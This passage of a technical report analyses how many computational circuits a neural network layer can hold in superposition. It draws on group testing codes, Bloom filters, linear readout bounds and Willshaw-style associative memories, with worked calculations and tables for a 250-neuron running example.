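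Two circuits with steps a and b can share two neurons only if i·a = j·b for some whole numbers i and j from 1 to 5. The method avoids this by using only steps of the form p × 6ⁿ, where p has no prime factor smaller than 7. A block of 250 neurons allows 17 such steps: 1, 6, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19, 23, 29, 31, 36, 37, 41, 42, 43, 47 and 49. The longest steps leave room for few circuits (only five with a step of 49). All 17 steps together give 557 circuits, which use 27% of the available pairs of neurons.

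Linsefors wrote in a comment on *Rotations in Superposition* that a cleverer allocation might allow a somewhat larger S. Kautz and Singleton's construction is such an allocation. It divides the block into S groups of q neurons, where q is a prime number and at least S. Each circuit has its own pair of whole numbers, a and b, from 0 to q − 1, so there are q² circuits. In group x, the circuit uses the neuron whose number is the remainder when a + bx is divided by q. Each circuit's neurons form a straight line, and two different lines cross at most once, so two circuits share at most one neuron. In the three-by-three grid, the columns are the groups, and the lines are the three rows and the six diagonals. With suitable arithmetic, q can also be a power of a prime, such as 25.

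For S = 6 and q = 41, this gives 1,681 circuits on 246 neurons, three times as many as the prime-step method. S = 10 and q = 25 give 625 circuits on 250 neurons, so the experiment's 557 circuits could have had ten neurons each instead of six without breaking the rule. About 38% of pairs would collide instead of 13%, but each collision would shift an idle circuit's average by a tenth of the active circuit's value instead of a sixth.

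Using curves of higher degree instead of lines allows many more circuits. Two curves of degree λ cross at most λ times, and there are q^(λ+1) such curves. *Sparse Combinatorial Group Testing* (2017) shows that with S = λz + 1 neurons per circuit, this construction is z-disjunct and uses nearly the fewest neurons possible for circuits of that size. The table compares several choices that fit into 250 neurons.

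| Construction | S | Neurons | Most neurons two circuits share | Circuits | Guaranteed for up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime steps | 6 | 250 | 1 | 557 | 5 active |
| Lines, q = 16 | 15 | 240 | 1 | 256 | 14 active |
| Lines, q = 25 | 10 | 250 | 1 | 625 | 9 active |
| Lines, q = 41 | 6 | 246 | 1 | 1,681 | 5 active |
| Lines, q = 61 | 4 | 244 | 1 | 3,721 | 3 active |
| Degree 2, q = 32 | 7 | 224 | 2 | 32,768 | 3 active |
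| Degree 3, q = 25 | 10 | 250 | 3 | 390,625 | 3 active |
| Degree 4, q = 19 | 13 | 247 | 4 | 2,476,099 | 3 active |

When rare failures are acceptable, the same construction also works well if the circuits use fewer neurons. *On the Optimality of the Kautz-Singleton Construction in Probabilistic Group Testing* (2018) proves that the number of neurons it needs then grows as z log T, the best possible rate, compared with z²(log T / log z)² for a full guarantee. *Improved Constants in the Kautz-Singleton Construction for Probabilistic Group Testing* (2026) makes this result more precise, but only when z is at least of order (log T)², far more than three active circuits out of 557.

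With so few active circuits, a full guarantee takes few neurons. Curves of degree 2 with q = 9 and S = 7 give 729 circuits on 63 neurons, and no three of them cover another. The Bloom filter needs about 83 neurons for 557 circuits and still makes one false positive per thousand inputs. The full guarantee takes many neurons only when many circuits are active.

Limiting circuits to one shared neuron is therefore much stricter than the guarantee requires. For a fixed S, the number of circuits can then grow only as the square of N. The estimate for multi-layer computation has the same power of N, but there it comes from noise rather than from counting pairs of neurons. Allowing four shared neurons raises the maximum number of circuits from thousands to millions, but three active circuits could then turn on 12 of an idle circuit's 13 neurons. A test of whether all 13 are on would still give the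 right answer, but a linear readout would average them and show the idle circuit as almost fully active.

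## What changes when neurons add their inputs and are read by weighted sums?

The formulas for Bloom filters and classical group testing assume that each neuron is either on or off, and that a circuit is read as active only if all its neurons are on. In a real layer, a shared neuron receives the sum of its circuits' signals, and the next layer takes a weighted sum of many neurons and applies a threshold. If other circuits turn on a third of an idle circuit's neurons, a Bloom filter would read that circuit as inactive, but the average over its neurons would be about a third of full strength and may cross the threshold.

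### Partial coverage

Suppose every active circuit has the value 1, and the next layer treats a circuit as on when the average over its S neurons is at least θ. If active circuits cover j of an idle circuit's neurons, once each, its average is j/S. The idle circuit therefore misfires when j is at least θS. With random assignment, active circuits cover each neuron with a probability equal to the fill, f, so the misfire rate is the upper tail of a binomial distribution:

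misfire rate ≈ Σ C(S, j) · f^j · (1 − f)^(S−j), summed over j from θS (rounded up) to S.

At θ = 1 only the last term remains. It is f^S, which is Bloom's formula.

To see how fast the tail shrinks as S grows, pick a number r greater than 1 and give each outcome j the weight r^j. Every outcome in the tail has a weight of at least r^(θS), so the tail's probability is at most the average weight divided by r^(θS), which equals [(1 − f + rf)/r^θ]^S. The best choice is r = θ(1 − f)/(f(1 − θ)), and it gives

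misfire rate ≤ e^(−S·D), where D = θ ln(θ/f) + (1 − θ) ln[(1 − θ)/(1 − f)].

D is the relative entropy between θ and the fill. It is zero when the two are equal and grows as they move apart. The bound holds only while the fill is below θ. Once the fill exceeds θ, most idle circuits misfire.

In the running example, with three active circuits, the fill is 7%. D is 2.66 for θ = 1 and 0.156 for θ = 1/4, so a circuit needs 17 times as many neurons at the lower threshold to get the same exponent. The lower threshold applies to the hand-built rotation circuits, whose on-indicators remove only values below 0.25.

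The table was calculated for this report from the binomial formula and is not a published result. The block gets wider while the connection density stays at 2.4%, with three active circuits and 554 idle ones.

| Block width N | S | Misfire rate, θ = 1 | Misfire rate, θ = 1/4 | Misfires per input, θ = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 6 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.061 | 34 |
| 1,000 | 24 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.0054 | 3 |
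| 2,500 | 60 | 6 × 10⁻⁷⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.007 |
| 5,000 | 120 | 4 × 10⁻¹³⁹ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |

At N = 250, an idle circuit misfires if at least two of its six neurons are covered, and about 34 idle circuits meet that condition on each input. Adding inputs makes this slightly worse because a neuron shared by two active circuits counts twice, which raises the misfire rate from 6.1% to about 6.7%.

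The misfire rate still falls exponentially as the block widens, so partial coverage doesn't rule out an exponential number of circuits for simple detection. But Bloom's recipe of filling half the block no longer works. Even doubling S to 12 in the original block would nearly double the fill and raise the misfire rate to 22%, so the best density is much lower than Bloom's.

A threshold close to 1 would avoid most misfires but miss active circuits with small values or damaged signals. *How do neurons operate on sparse distributed representations?* (2016) analyses this trade-off for biological neurons. In its model, a segment of a neuron's input branches has s synapses and responds when at least θ of them are active, so noise can silence up to s − θ synapses without causing a miss.

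False positives can stay rare when the threshold is slightly below full coverage. *Properties of Sparse Distributed Representations and their Application to Hierarchical Temporal Memory* (2015) gives an example with 20 patterns of 20 bits each, stored together in one row of 1,024 bits. A random pattern matches on all 20 bits about once in 5 billion tries, and on at least 19 about once in 123 million. With a row of 2,048 bits, a random pattern matches on at least 18 bits only once in 223 billion tries.

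### What sums could tell a better decoder

Adding also helps because a sum carries more information than an OR. In *quantitative* (or *additive*) group testing, each test returns the number of sick people in the pool. Aldridge and colleagues trace the problem to coin-weighing puzzles that Erdős and Rényi studied.

Suppose any of four coins may be counterfeit, and a weighing reveals how many counterfeits are on the scale. Three weighings are enough to find every counterfeit: coins 1 and 2, coins 1 and 3, and coins 2, 3 and 4. Adding the three results counts coins 1, 2 and 3 twice and coin 4 once, so the total is odd exactly when coin 4 is counterfeit. The other three coins can then be worked out by algebra. Three OR tests could not do this, because they have only eight possible outcomes and there are 16 possible sets of counterfeits.

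However, no weighted sum with a threshold can detect whether coin 4 is counterfeit, so the next layer can't read this in one step even though the results contain the information. The results are (0, 0, 0) if all the coins are genuine, (2, 2, 2) if coins 1, 2 and 3 are counterfeit, and (1, 1, 1) if coins 1 and 4 are counterfeit. Coin 4 is counterfeit only in the third case. But the value of any weighted sum for (1, 1, 1) is exactly halfway between its values for the other two cases, so it can't be above a threshold that both of them are below.

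According to Aldridge and colleagues, sums reduce the number of tests from order z log(T/z) to order z log(T/z)/log z when the decoder is unrestricted. For three active circuits out of 557, a sum has four possible values and so carries at most two bits, which lowers the counting bound from 25 neurons to 13. Decoding sums quickly is difficult even for an ordinary computer program. *Near optimal efficient decoding from pooled data* (2021) notes that earlier fast algorithms needed more tests than necessary by a factor of order log T.

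*The Noisy Quantitative Group Testing Problem* (Li, Sangwan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a much simpler decoder that resembles a linear readout. Each person joins each pool with probability 1/2. A person's score is the sum of the results of all the pools they joined, and the decoder picks the z people with the highest scores. Over N tests, a sick person scores N/4 higher than a healthy person on average, while the other sick people add random variation of order √(zN). Every sick person reliably outscores every healthy one only if N is at least of order z log T, so this decoder loses the whole advantage of sums over ORs. For 557 people with three sick, the paper's guarantee starts at about 330 tests.

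Noise can remove the advantage too. The same paper shows that if each sum has a random error with variance σ², even the best decoder needs order z log(T/z)/log(1 + z/σ²) tests. Once σ² is about as large as z, the denominator is a constant. The loss is greater when a fixed fraction of all items is active. *Quantitative Group Testing and Pooled Data in the Linear Regime* (2024) cites a result that noise then raises the number of tests needed from order T/log T to at least order T log T.

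### Neurons with their own thresholds

The neurons that the circuits share can also apply thresholds, before the readout. A ReLU neuron with input weights of 1 and a bias of −1 outputs zero unless more than one input is on. The corresponding group testing problem is *threshold group testing*, which Damaschke introduced in 2006. A test is positive if its pool contains at least t sick people, and t = 1 is the classical case. *Applications of Derandomization Theory in Coding* (2011) points out that if fewer than t people are sick in total, every test is negative and nobody can be identified.

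A higher threshold t need not make testing harder, because adding t − 1 people known to be sick to every pool turns the tests back into ordinary ones. Changing a neuron's bias does the same in a network. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Threshold Group Testing* (van der Hofstad, Müller and Riddlesden, 2026) studies random designs in which everyone joins the same number of pools, with z growing as a power of T. The threshold doesn't affect the number of tests needed when the exponent is small, but fewer tests are needed at higher thresholds when the exponent is larger. The proof is complete for t = 2 and depends on an unproved inequality for higher t.

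So when activity is very sparse, giving the shared neurons a higher threshold does little to improve detection. For a guarantee that covers every set of sick people, the known upper bound at fixed t is of order z² log(T/z), which contains the same z² factor as the bound for disjunct codes.

### How wide must a layer be for linear readout?

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, studied layers whose neurons simply add their inputs. Each of T features has a direction, which is a list of N numbers, one per neuron. The layer's activations are the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. Each feature has a probe, a fixed list of N weights, and the next layer reads the feature by taking the weighted sum of the activations. At most z features are nonzero, with values between −1 and 1, and every probe must recover its feature's value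 to within ε for every such input.

If the readout doesn't have to be a fixed weighted sum, this is the standard problem of *compressed sensing*, which recovers a sparse list of numbers from a smaller number of weighted sums. Candès, Romberg, Tao and Donoho showed in 2006 that order z log(T/z) neurons are enough for exact recovery. The decoder chooses the list with the smallest sum of absolute values among all lists of feature values that would produce the observed activations. It has to solve a new optimisation problem for each input, which a single layer can't do.

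For fixed weighted sums, Garg and colleagues proved that order z² log T neurons are enough and that at least order

(z²/log z) · log(T/z)

are necessary, for a fixed ε. For a fixed number of active features, T can still grow exponentially with the width. The cost of linear readout shows in z, since doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the required width instead of doubling it.

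The proof that z² log T is enough takes random directions with entries ±1/√N and uses each direction as its own probe. The overlap of two directions (the sum of the products of their entries) is an average of N random signs, and it exceeds a size μ with probability at most 2e^(−Nμ²/2). There are about T²/2 pairs, so all the overlaps are probably below μ once N is somewhat above (4/μ²) ln T. Each active feature then adds an error of at most μ to any reading, so z of them add at most zμ. Setting μ = ε/z keeps the total error within ε and gives N of about 4z² ln T/ε².

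The lower bound is harder, because the probes may differ from the directions. Put the response of every probe to every feature into a table with T rows and T columns. The entries on the diagonal must be close to 1, because each probe has to detect its own feature. The table's rank, meaning the number of independent rows, is at most N. The proof then has three steps:

- A theorem by Alon says that a table with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. If N is too small, every group of about T/4z features therefore contains a pair with interference above ε/z.
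- Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, turns this into a statement about a single feature. If every large group contains an interfering pair, there are so many such pairs that some probe picks up more than ε/z from at least 2z other features.
- At least z of these 2z responses have the same sign. Activating those z features together produces an error above ε, which contradicts the requirement.

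Adding a bias and an activation function to the readout doesn't avoid the bound. Garg and colleagues show this for features that are either 0 or 1, where the readout only has to be positive when its feature is on. An increasing activation function keeps readings in the same order, so if the final outputs separate "on" from "off", a suitable threshold on the weighted sums would too. The lower bound for those sums is again of order (z²/log z) log(T/z).

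The bounds for disjunct codes have the same form, with the square of z and a gap of about log z between the upper and lower bounds. One step in both lower-bound arguments is to find an item that many others each disturb a little, then activate enough of those others together. Nobody seems to have pointed out this match, and Garg and colleagues cite no work on group testing.

The line codes from group testing are an example of where the square comes from. If two circuits share at most one of their S neurons, z active circuits can raise an idle circuit's average to at most z/S. Keeping this bound below θ requires S to be greater than z/θ. A line code has at least S² neurons, so the block must have more than z²/θ² neurons.

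The guarantee covers fewer active circuits when the readout is an average instead of a check for full coverage. With S = 6 neurons per circuit, it covers five active circuits at θ = 1 but only one at θ = 1/4. With S = 10 it falls from nine to two, and with S = 15 from 14 to three. The guarantee is weaker for codes that let circuits share more neurons. In the degree-2 code with 32,768 circuits, two circuits may share two of their seven neurons, so a single active circuit can raise an idle circuit's readout above 1/4.

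### Every active set, or almost every one

All of these quadratic bounds cover every possible set of active features. With random directions, each active feature adds an error of order 1/√N with a random sign. For a typical set of z active features, these errors partly cancel and total about √(z/N), while for the worst set they can total as much as z/√N.

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, worked out the effect for a fixed set of active features with random directions. Without other noise, all readings are accurate to within ε with probability 1 − δ if

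N ≥ (2z/ε²) · ln(2T/δ).

This gives 279 neurons for three active features out of 557, an error below 1/2 and a 99% chance of success. The random construction of Garg and colleagues needs 1,242 neurons for a 99% chance that one code works for every set. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found the same difference for readouts with a bias and a ReLU. In their model, a layer can handle typical sets of up to order N/log T active features, but it is guaranteed to handle all sets only up to about √(N/log T).

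Sparse assignments of circuits to neurons behave similarly. In the running example, the average over an idle circuit's six neurons has an expected value of zS/N, or about 0.07. Its standard deviation is about √(z/N), or 0.11, for any S much smaller than N, because higher redundancy makes errors smaller but more frequent, and these two effects on the standard deviation cancel out.

The table compares the growth rates, leaving out constants.

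| Readout | Neurons for every active set | Neurons for almost every set |
|---|---|---|
| OR neurons, check for full coverage | between z² log T/log z and z² log T | z log T |
| Sums, fixed weights and a threshold | between (z²/log z) log(T/z) and z² log T | z log T |
| Sums, compressed sensing | z log(T/z) | z log(T/z) |

In the last column, a simple threshold can be nearly as good as an optimising decoder. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, found the exact constant for random directions and random active sets when z and T are large. A threshold on each reading works once N exceeds

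z · (√(2 ln z) + √(2 ln(T − z)))².

When ln z is much smaller than ln T, the threshold needs about 2z ln T neurons. The Lasso, a common optimisation method for sparse recovery, needs the same number to first order. When ln z is close to ln T, the threshold needs about 8z ln z neurons, and optimisation can work with far fewer. If an opponent who knows the directions chooses the active set, the required width is again of order z² log T. The paper proves this for readouts that compute the AND of two features.

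A network can compute correctly on almost every set of active features and still have a large expected number of errors. Bloom's formula gives the expected number, which *The Ball and the Box* shows can be misleading when many outputs share the same readings. One simulation had 1,024 active features out of 1,024⁶⁴ and computed the AND of every pair. All 4,096 random trials were free of errors, yet the expected number of errors per trial was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. Very rarely, one feature's reading is unusually high and causes errors in an enormous number of pairs at once. Detecting features doesn't have this problem, because the expected number of errors and the share of sets with any error lead to the same required width.

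### Missed detections

A weighted sum, like a Bloom filter, never misses an active circuit if all values and weights are positive. With negative weights, other active circuits can lower a reading as well as raise it. Suppose three active circuits each have the value 1, and two of them each have an overlap of −0.3 with the third. The third circuit's reading is then 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so a threshold of 1/2 would miss it.

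Vompa distinguishes false positives, which can occur when all z active features interfere with an idle one, from false negatives, which can occur when the other z − 1 active features interfere with an active one. A threshold can separate idle features from active ones only if the highest idle reading is below the lowest active reading. For a similar reason, Bloom filter variants that store counts need guarantees against both kinds of error. *Neural Distributed Autoassociative Memories* (2017) describes one such variant, an "autoscaling" filter, which has probability bounds on both true and false positives.

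With signed weights, overlaps between circuits no longer always raise the readout, but they can cause misses. Signed weights also let each circuit use every neuron in the block without filling it up. For N = 250 and three active circuits with the value 1 and random signed directions, a normal approximation (also calculated here) gives one false positive in about 700 inputs and one miss in about 30 million at a threshold of 1/2. At the same threshold, six-neuron circuits with positive weights would give about three false positives per input. Vompa compared a similar normal approximation with simulations of 40,000 trials per setting and found it close when failures were rare.

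These figures depend on active circuits having a value of exactly 1. If one circuit has the value 0.6 and the other two have 1, the first circuit's reading falls below 1/2 about one time in eight. Lowering the threshold to 1/4 would make such misses very rare, but about six idle circuits would then appear active on each input. Such dense codes also conflict with the known multi-layer constructions, as Bloom's optimum does.

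## What do sparse-code memories predict about stored connections?

The Bloom filter and group testing bounds depend on how many neurons the active circuits use, so the number of stored circuits T hardly matters. But each circuit's weights stay in the host even while the circuit is idle. The oldest analysis of this crowding considers a memory for pairs of sparse patterns. In that memory, T can be at most roughly the square of the network's width, even if only one pattern is in use at a time.

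### The Willshaw memory

In the 1960s, several researchers compared human memory to a hologram, which spreads every stored image over the whole plate. *Non-Holographic Associative Memory* (Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins, 1969) showed that a grid of on-off switches could do the same job more simply.

This grid is the sparse-code memory introduced earlier, in which N input lines cross N output lines with a switch at each crossing. Storing a pair of patterns with S active lines each turns on the S² switches where those lines cross, some of which may already be on. During recall, an output line fires if all S active input lines reach it through switches that are on.

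The 1969 paper has an example with eight lines on each side and four stored pairs.

| Input lines | Stored output lines | Recalled output lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 6, 7 | 3, 4, 6, 7 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 1, 5, 7 | 1, 5, 7 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 2, 3, 6 | 2, 3, 6 |
| 1, 3, 7 | 3, 4, 8 | 3, 4, 8 |

Each of the four pairs uses nine crossings, and four of these 36 are repeats, so 32 of the 64 switches are on. The only mistake is the stray line 3 in the first row. The fourth pair connected that line to inputs 1 and 3, and the third pair connected it to input 2, so all three inputs in the first pattern are connected to it.

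In a neural network, the lines are neurons in two successive layers, and the switches are weights that can only be 0 or 1. According to Sommer and Palm, Steinbuch had described the same memory in the early 1960s under the name "Lernmatrix".

### A Bloom filter in the weights

Each output neuron of this memory is a Bloom filter. It is active in the output patterns of about TS/N of the stored pairs, and its N incoming connections record the input patterns of those pairs.

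| Bloom filter | One output neuron |
|---|---|
| bits in the row | N incoming connections |
| inserted words | input patterns of about TS/N pairs |
| positions per word | S active input neurons |
| a queried word passes | all S connections are on, so the neuron fires |

The words inserted in the earlier filter were the z active circuits. Here, each neuron has a filter whose words are all the stored patterns that involve that neuron, whether or not they are being recalled. In the running example (N = 250, S = 6, T = 557), each neuron's filter contains about 13 words, compared with three in the filter formed by the active circuits.

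*Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* gives Bloom's formula, in different notation, as the probability that a single Willshaw neuron wrongly classifies a new pattern as learned. *A neural theory for counting memories* describes a fruit fly neuron that seems to have a similar function, signalling whether an odour is new. Each exposure to an odour weakens the synapses from the cells it activates, so a familiar odour produces a smaller response. The synapses from the other cells strengthen slightly, whereas adding an item to a Bloom filter leaves the other bits unchanged.

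The whole grid can also act as one large filter for pairs, as Willshaw (1971) worked out in *Models of Distributed Associative Memory* a year after Bloom's paper. A pair counts as familiar if all S² of its switches are on, so a new pair is wrongly accepted with a probability of about q^(S²), where q is the fraction of switches that are on. Sterne (2012) later started with the filter and built a memory from it in *Efficient and robust associative memory from a generalized Bloom filter*.

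### How many pairs fit?

Storing one random pair turns on a given switch with probability S²/N². After T pairs, the *matrix fill*, the fraction of switches that are on, is

q = 1 − (1 − S²/N²)^T ≈ 1 − exp(−TS²/N²).

An output neuron that should stay silent fires if all S of its connections from the active inputs happen to be on, which has probability q^S. Nearly all of the N output neurons should stay silent, so the expected number of stray neurons per recall is about N·q^S. Willshaw and his co-authors accepted one stray neuron per recall. Setting N·q^S = 1 gives

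S = ln N / ln(1/q).

The remaining choice is how full the grid should be, and they settled it by counting information. Choosing S neurons out of N takes about S log₂ N bits, so T output patterns contain about TS log₂ N bits. Substituting the expressions for T and S turns this into

information ≈ N² · ln q · ln(1 − q) / ln 2 bits.

The product ln q · ln(1 − q) also appeared in the calculation of the best Bloom filter, and it is again largest at q = 1/2. Half the switches should therefore be on, and

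S ≈ log₂ N, T ≈ ln 2 · N²/S².

Under Bloom's rule, S should be 0.69N divided by the number of inserted words. Substituting TS/N for the number of words also gives the capacity in pairs.

At this optimum, the memory holds ln 2, or about 0.69, bits per connection, while a table of bits with no sharing could hold one bit per connection. An ordinary Bloom filter has the same loss, since it needs 1/ln 2 times as many bits as the theoretical minimum.

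The limit of 0.69 applies to very large grids. For N = 1,024, with half the switches on and one stray neuron per recall, Willshaw calculated about 0.53 bits per connection. The memory can get closer to the limit by storing more pairs and recalling each one less accurately, so a high bit count does not guarantee accurate recall. Palm (1980), in *On associative memory*, calculated that a grid of 100 × 100 switches can store more than 6,500 bits, or 0.65 per switch, and a grid of 1,000 × 1,000 more than 688,000, or 0.688 per switch. Palm also showed that the total grows in proportion to the number of switches. Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel (2014), in *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses*, derived corrections for finite size that accurately reproduce simulations with tens of thousands of neurons.

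For N = 250, log₂ N is about 8, and the formula allows 677 pairs. The running example has slightly smaller patterns, with S = 6. If its 557 circuits only had to switch on their own neurons in the next layer's block, the matrix fill would be 27%. Each neuron that should stay silent would fire with probability about 0.0004, so about one recall in ten would include a stray neuron.

The rule S ≈ log₂ N maximises the information stored, but smaller patterns allow more pairs. At one stray neuron per recall, the grid holds about 890 pairs with S = 6 and about 1,200 with S = 3. But with S = 3, the stray neuron makes up a quarter of the recalled pattern. This larger share of error favours patterns of at least logarithmic size when a network needs a good signal from each circuit, though it does not show whether the same rule suits multi-layer circuits.

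However, S cannot grow in proportion to N. The survey *Neural Distributed Autoassociative Memories* notes that Willshaw networks stop working in the large-N limit if each pattern uses a fixed fraction of the neurons and the number of patterns grows in proportion to N. The exponent TS²/N² then grows with N, and nearly every switch ends up on. If the running example kept its connection density of 2.4% and its ratio of circuits to neurons, then at N = 2,500 the matrix fill would be 96% and about 200 stray neurons would fire on each recall. When pattern size grows only logarithmically with N, the survey reports a capacity of order (N/ln N)², with matching upper and lower bounds for the Willshaw network.

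The square arises because each stored pair needs S² of the N² shared connections. *On associative neural networks for sparse patterns with huge capacities* (2026) analyses memories with a weight for every group of n neurons instead of every pair of neurons. These memories have on the order of N^n weights, so they can store many more patterns, but an ordinary neural network layer has only pairwise weights.

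### Several patterns at once

A host network usually has more than one active circuit, so its weights have to handle several input patterns at once. The following estimate, calculated for this report, extends Willshaw's treatment of inputs with extra active lines.

Suppose z stored patterns arrive together and activate zS input neurons. Every output neuron that should fire receives at least S inputs, so a threshold of S avoids misses. A higher threshold would block more stray neurons but would also silence some correct ones. A neuron that should stay silent receives qzS inputs on average. This is below the threshold only if q is less than 1/z. For a lightly filled grid, q is about TS²/N², which gives the rough condition

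T < N²/(zS²).

Staying just below this limit is not enough, because many silent neurons receive more inputs than average. There are at most (ez)^S ways to choose S of the zS active inputs, so a silent neuron fires with probability at most (ezq)^S. If q is 1/(2ez), this is at most (1/2)^S, and S = log₂ N again keeps the expected number of stray neurons at or below one. The number of pairs is then about N²/(2ezS²). Capacity is still proportional to 1/z, but about 5.4 times lower than under the rough condition.

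The table gives the results for N = 250 and S = 6. The last two columns use the full binomial formula.

| Patterns together (z) | Rough limit N²/(zS²) | Stray neurons per recall with 557 pairs | Most pairs with one stray neuron per recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,736 | 0.1 | 887 |
| 2 | 868 | 20 | 276 |
| 3 | 579 | 86 | 168 |

With three patterns together, the 557 pairs are just within the rough limit, but more than a third of the neurons that should stay silent would fire. The clean capacity of 168 is lower than the 250 pairs that would fit if each had a private neuron. Sharing neurons starts to fit more pairs than private neurons in wider blocks, because the capacity grows almost as the square of N. At N = 2,500, with S = 12 and three patterns together, the cautious formula allows about 2,660 pairs, compared with 2,500 if each had a private neuron.

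Willshaw found a similarly steep loss for a grid with a million lines on each side. With a clean input, the grid could store about two billion pairs at a matrix fill of 45%. If half of the active input lines were wrong and a tenth of the right ones were missing, the best fill was 12%, and the capacity fell to about 400 million pairs.

The condition gives the same quadratic growth as the estimate for multi-layer circuits in *Circuits in Superposition 2*. It also shows why the exponential numbers from Bloom's formula are a poor guide to how many circuits a network can compute. A block of 250 neurons has enough activation patterns to label 10¹⁷ circuits but only 62,500 connections to the next block, and every circuit needs some of them.

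### Later random codes

Pentti Kanerva's *sparse distributed memory*, from 1988, deals with crowding by letting stored items cancel each other out. A typical version has a million storage locations, each with a random 1,000-bit address and a row of 1,000 counters. To write a 1,000-bit word, the memory finds the roughly 1,000 locations whose addresses differ from the word's address in at most 451 bits. At each of these locations, it adds 1 to the counter for every 1 in the word and subtracts 1 for every 0. To read the word back, it sums the same locations' counters for each bit position and reads positive totals as 1s and negative totals as 0s.

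Two random addresses have only about one location in common, so the stored word contributes about 1,000 to each total, while 10,000 other words together contribute random noise of around 150. This noise grows only as the square root of the number of stored words because Kanerva's counters can go up or down. A Willshaw switch stays on once it is set, however many pairs use it, so its errors are all in the same direction. Kanerva's memory also tolerates errors in the address, because two similar addresses select many of the same locations.

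Leslie Valiant's *neuroidal model*, from the 1990s, describes how a brain could assign neurons to new concepts without a central plan. Each concept has a random set of neurons in a randomly wired network. The neurons that happen to receive connections from two concepts' sets represent the combination of those concepts. Suppose there are a million neurons, each connects to any other with probability 1/10,000, and each concept has 100 neurons. A given neuron then receives a connection from a given concept with probability about 1/100, and from both concepts with probability about 1/10,000. The combination therefore also gets about 100 neurons.

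Random allocation of this kind needs no table of assignments like the prime-step method, but the sizes of the neuron sets are unstable. If the two concepts have 120 neurons each, their combination gets 144, and combining two sets of that size gives 207. Repeated combination therefore needs a way to correct the sizes, just as repeated computation needs a way to correct values.

Subutai Ahmad and Jeff Hawkins studied neurons that check only a sample of a pattern. In *How do neurons operate on sparse distributed representations?*, the s synapses of a segment with threshold θ come from s of n cells. If a random a of the n cells are active, exactly b of them meet a synapse with probability

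C(s, b) · C(n − s, a − b) / C(n, a).

Adding this up from b = θ to b = s gives the false-positive rate. This sum is an exact version of the binomial formula for partial coverage, and the two differ little at the size of the running example. With 18 of 250 neurons covered, the exact formula gives a 6.2% probability that an idle circuit has at least two of its six neurons covered, and the binomial formula gives 6.4%.

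The false-positive rate falls quickly as the population grows. With 10,000 cells, 300 of them active, and 30 synapses per segment, a million segments can each store a different pattern. If a segment responds when at least 15 of its synapses are active, the probability that a random pattern sets off any of the million is about one in a billion. Each segment connects to only a tenth of the active cells in its pattern, and it still responds to the pattern when half of those cells are silent.

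Ahmad and Hawkins also let one segment store several patterns by mixing their synapses, which again makes it a Bloom filter in the weights. In *Properties of Sparse Distributed Representations and their Application to Hierarchical Temporal Memory*, each pattern has 40 active cells out of 65,536. If all 40 cells must match, a random new pattern matches a union of 1,000 stored patterns with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. This result is for random patterns, though. A segment that has learned two patterns can also respond to a mixture of half of each.

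### From recall to computation

Such mixtures limit what a Willshaw neuron can compute. Willshaw and two colleagues pointed out in 1970 that if two input patterns of equal size both fire an output neuron, any third pattern of that size made up of their active lines must fire it too. After learning to fire for 1-2-3 and for 4-5-6, a neuron also fires for 1-2-4, and no further training can prevent this, because storing more pairs only turns on more switches. Firing for the first two patterns but not for 1-2-4 requires negative weights or an extra layer.

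Recalling a sequence is also harder than recalling a single pattern. Willshaw tested this with a 64 × 64 grid of switches that stored a sequence by linking each pattern to the next. In theory, the grid could store 79 patterns of six active lines each, with about one stray neuron per separate recall. But when each output was used as the next input, the resulting sequence did not resemble the stored one. Recall became stable with 20 patterns of ten lines each. By the formula above, those settings reduce the expected number of stray neurons per step from 0.9 to about 0.004.

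So even for on-off patterns, a chain of recalls needed larger patterns and held only a quarter as many of them. The chain works because a threshold returns every neuron to exactly 0 or 1 at each step, provided that few enough stray neurons fire. A rotation circuit has to pass on values such as 0.8, which no threshold can restore once interference has changed them. Two pairs in a Willshaw memory can share a switch without loss, because both only need it to be on. A rotation circuit's weights are graded, so when two circuits share a connection in a host network, the connection's weight is the sum of what each needs, and each circuit receives the other's share as an error.

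## How many circuits can a multi-layer network provably compute?

The limit of roughly N²/(zS²) pairs for a Willshaw memory applies to binary patterns. Circuits that pass graded values through several layers have a similar limit of about N²/z², apart from logarithmic factors. Linda Linsefors and Lucius Bushnaq derived this limit in *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) by estimating how noise travels through their construction, but they did not prove it. A proved limit for simple logical functions also grows with N², but it comes from counting parameters rather than estimating noise.

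### Writing the circuits into the weights

In each layer, a circuit multiplies its d activations by its own d × d weight matrix w and applies a ReLU. The *embedding matrix* E copies the circuit's values onto its neurons in the host network, and the *unembedding matrix* U recovers them by averaging.

The host's weights from one layer to the next are

W = Σ E w U, summed over all T circuits.

Each term, read from right to left, recovers one circuit's values from the old layer, applies the circuit's weights, and copies the results onto that circuit's neurons in the new layer. A single circuit weight w becomes S² connections in the host network, each with strength w/S.

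All T terms are present in W on every input, including those of idle circuits.

The first layer is an exception because the host's designer can choose how the inputs enter it. The inputs can arrive with each circuit's first weights already applied, so the first layer never has to read one circuit's values from neurons that other circuits share. Linsefors and Bushnaq admit that this may be a sort of cheating, but a trained network could do the same. This method doesn't work from the second layer on.

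### Two kinds of error

Suppose an active circuit has the value v on its neurons in a block, and the host reads an idle circuit from the same block. The two circuits share a neuron with probability of about S²/N, and a shared neuron shifts the idle circuit's average by v/S. The mean squared error is

(S²/N) · (v/S)² = v²/N.

The redundancy S cancels. If z active circuits have uncorrelated values of size about 1, the squared errors they cause add up, and the typical error in an idle circuit is √(z/N). An active circuit receives errors only from the other z − 1 active circuits, so its typical error is √((z − 1)/N). This *overlap error* is the only error in the first layer.

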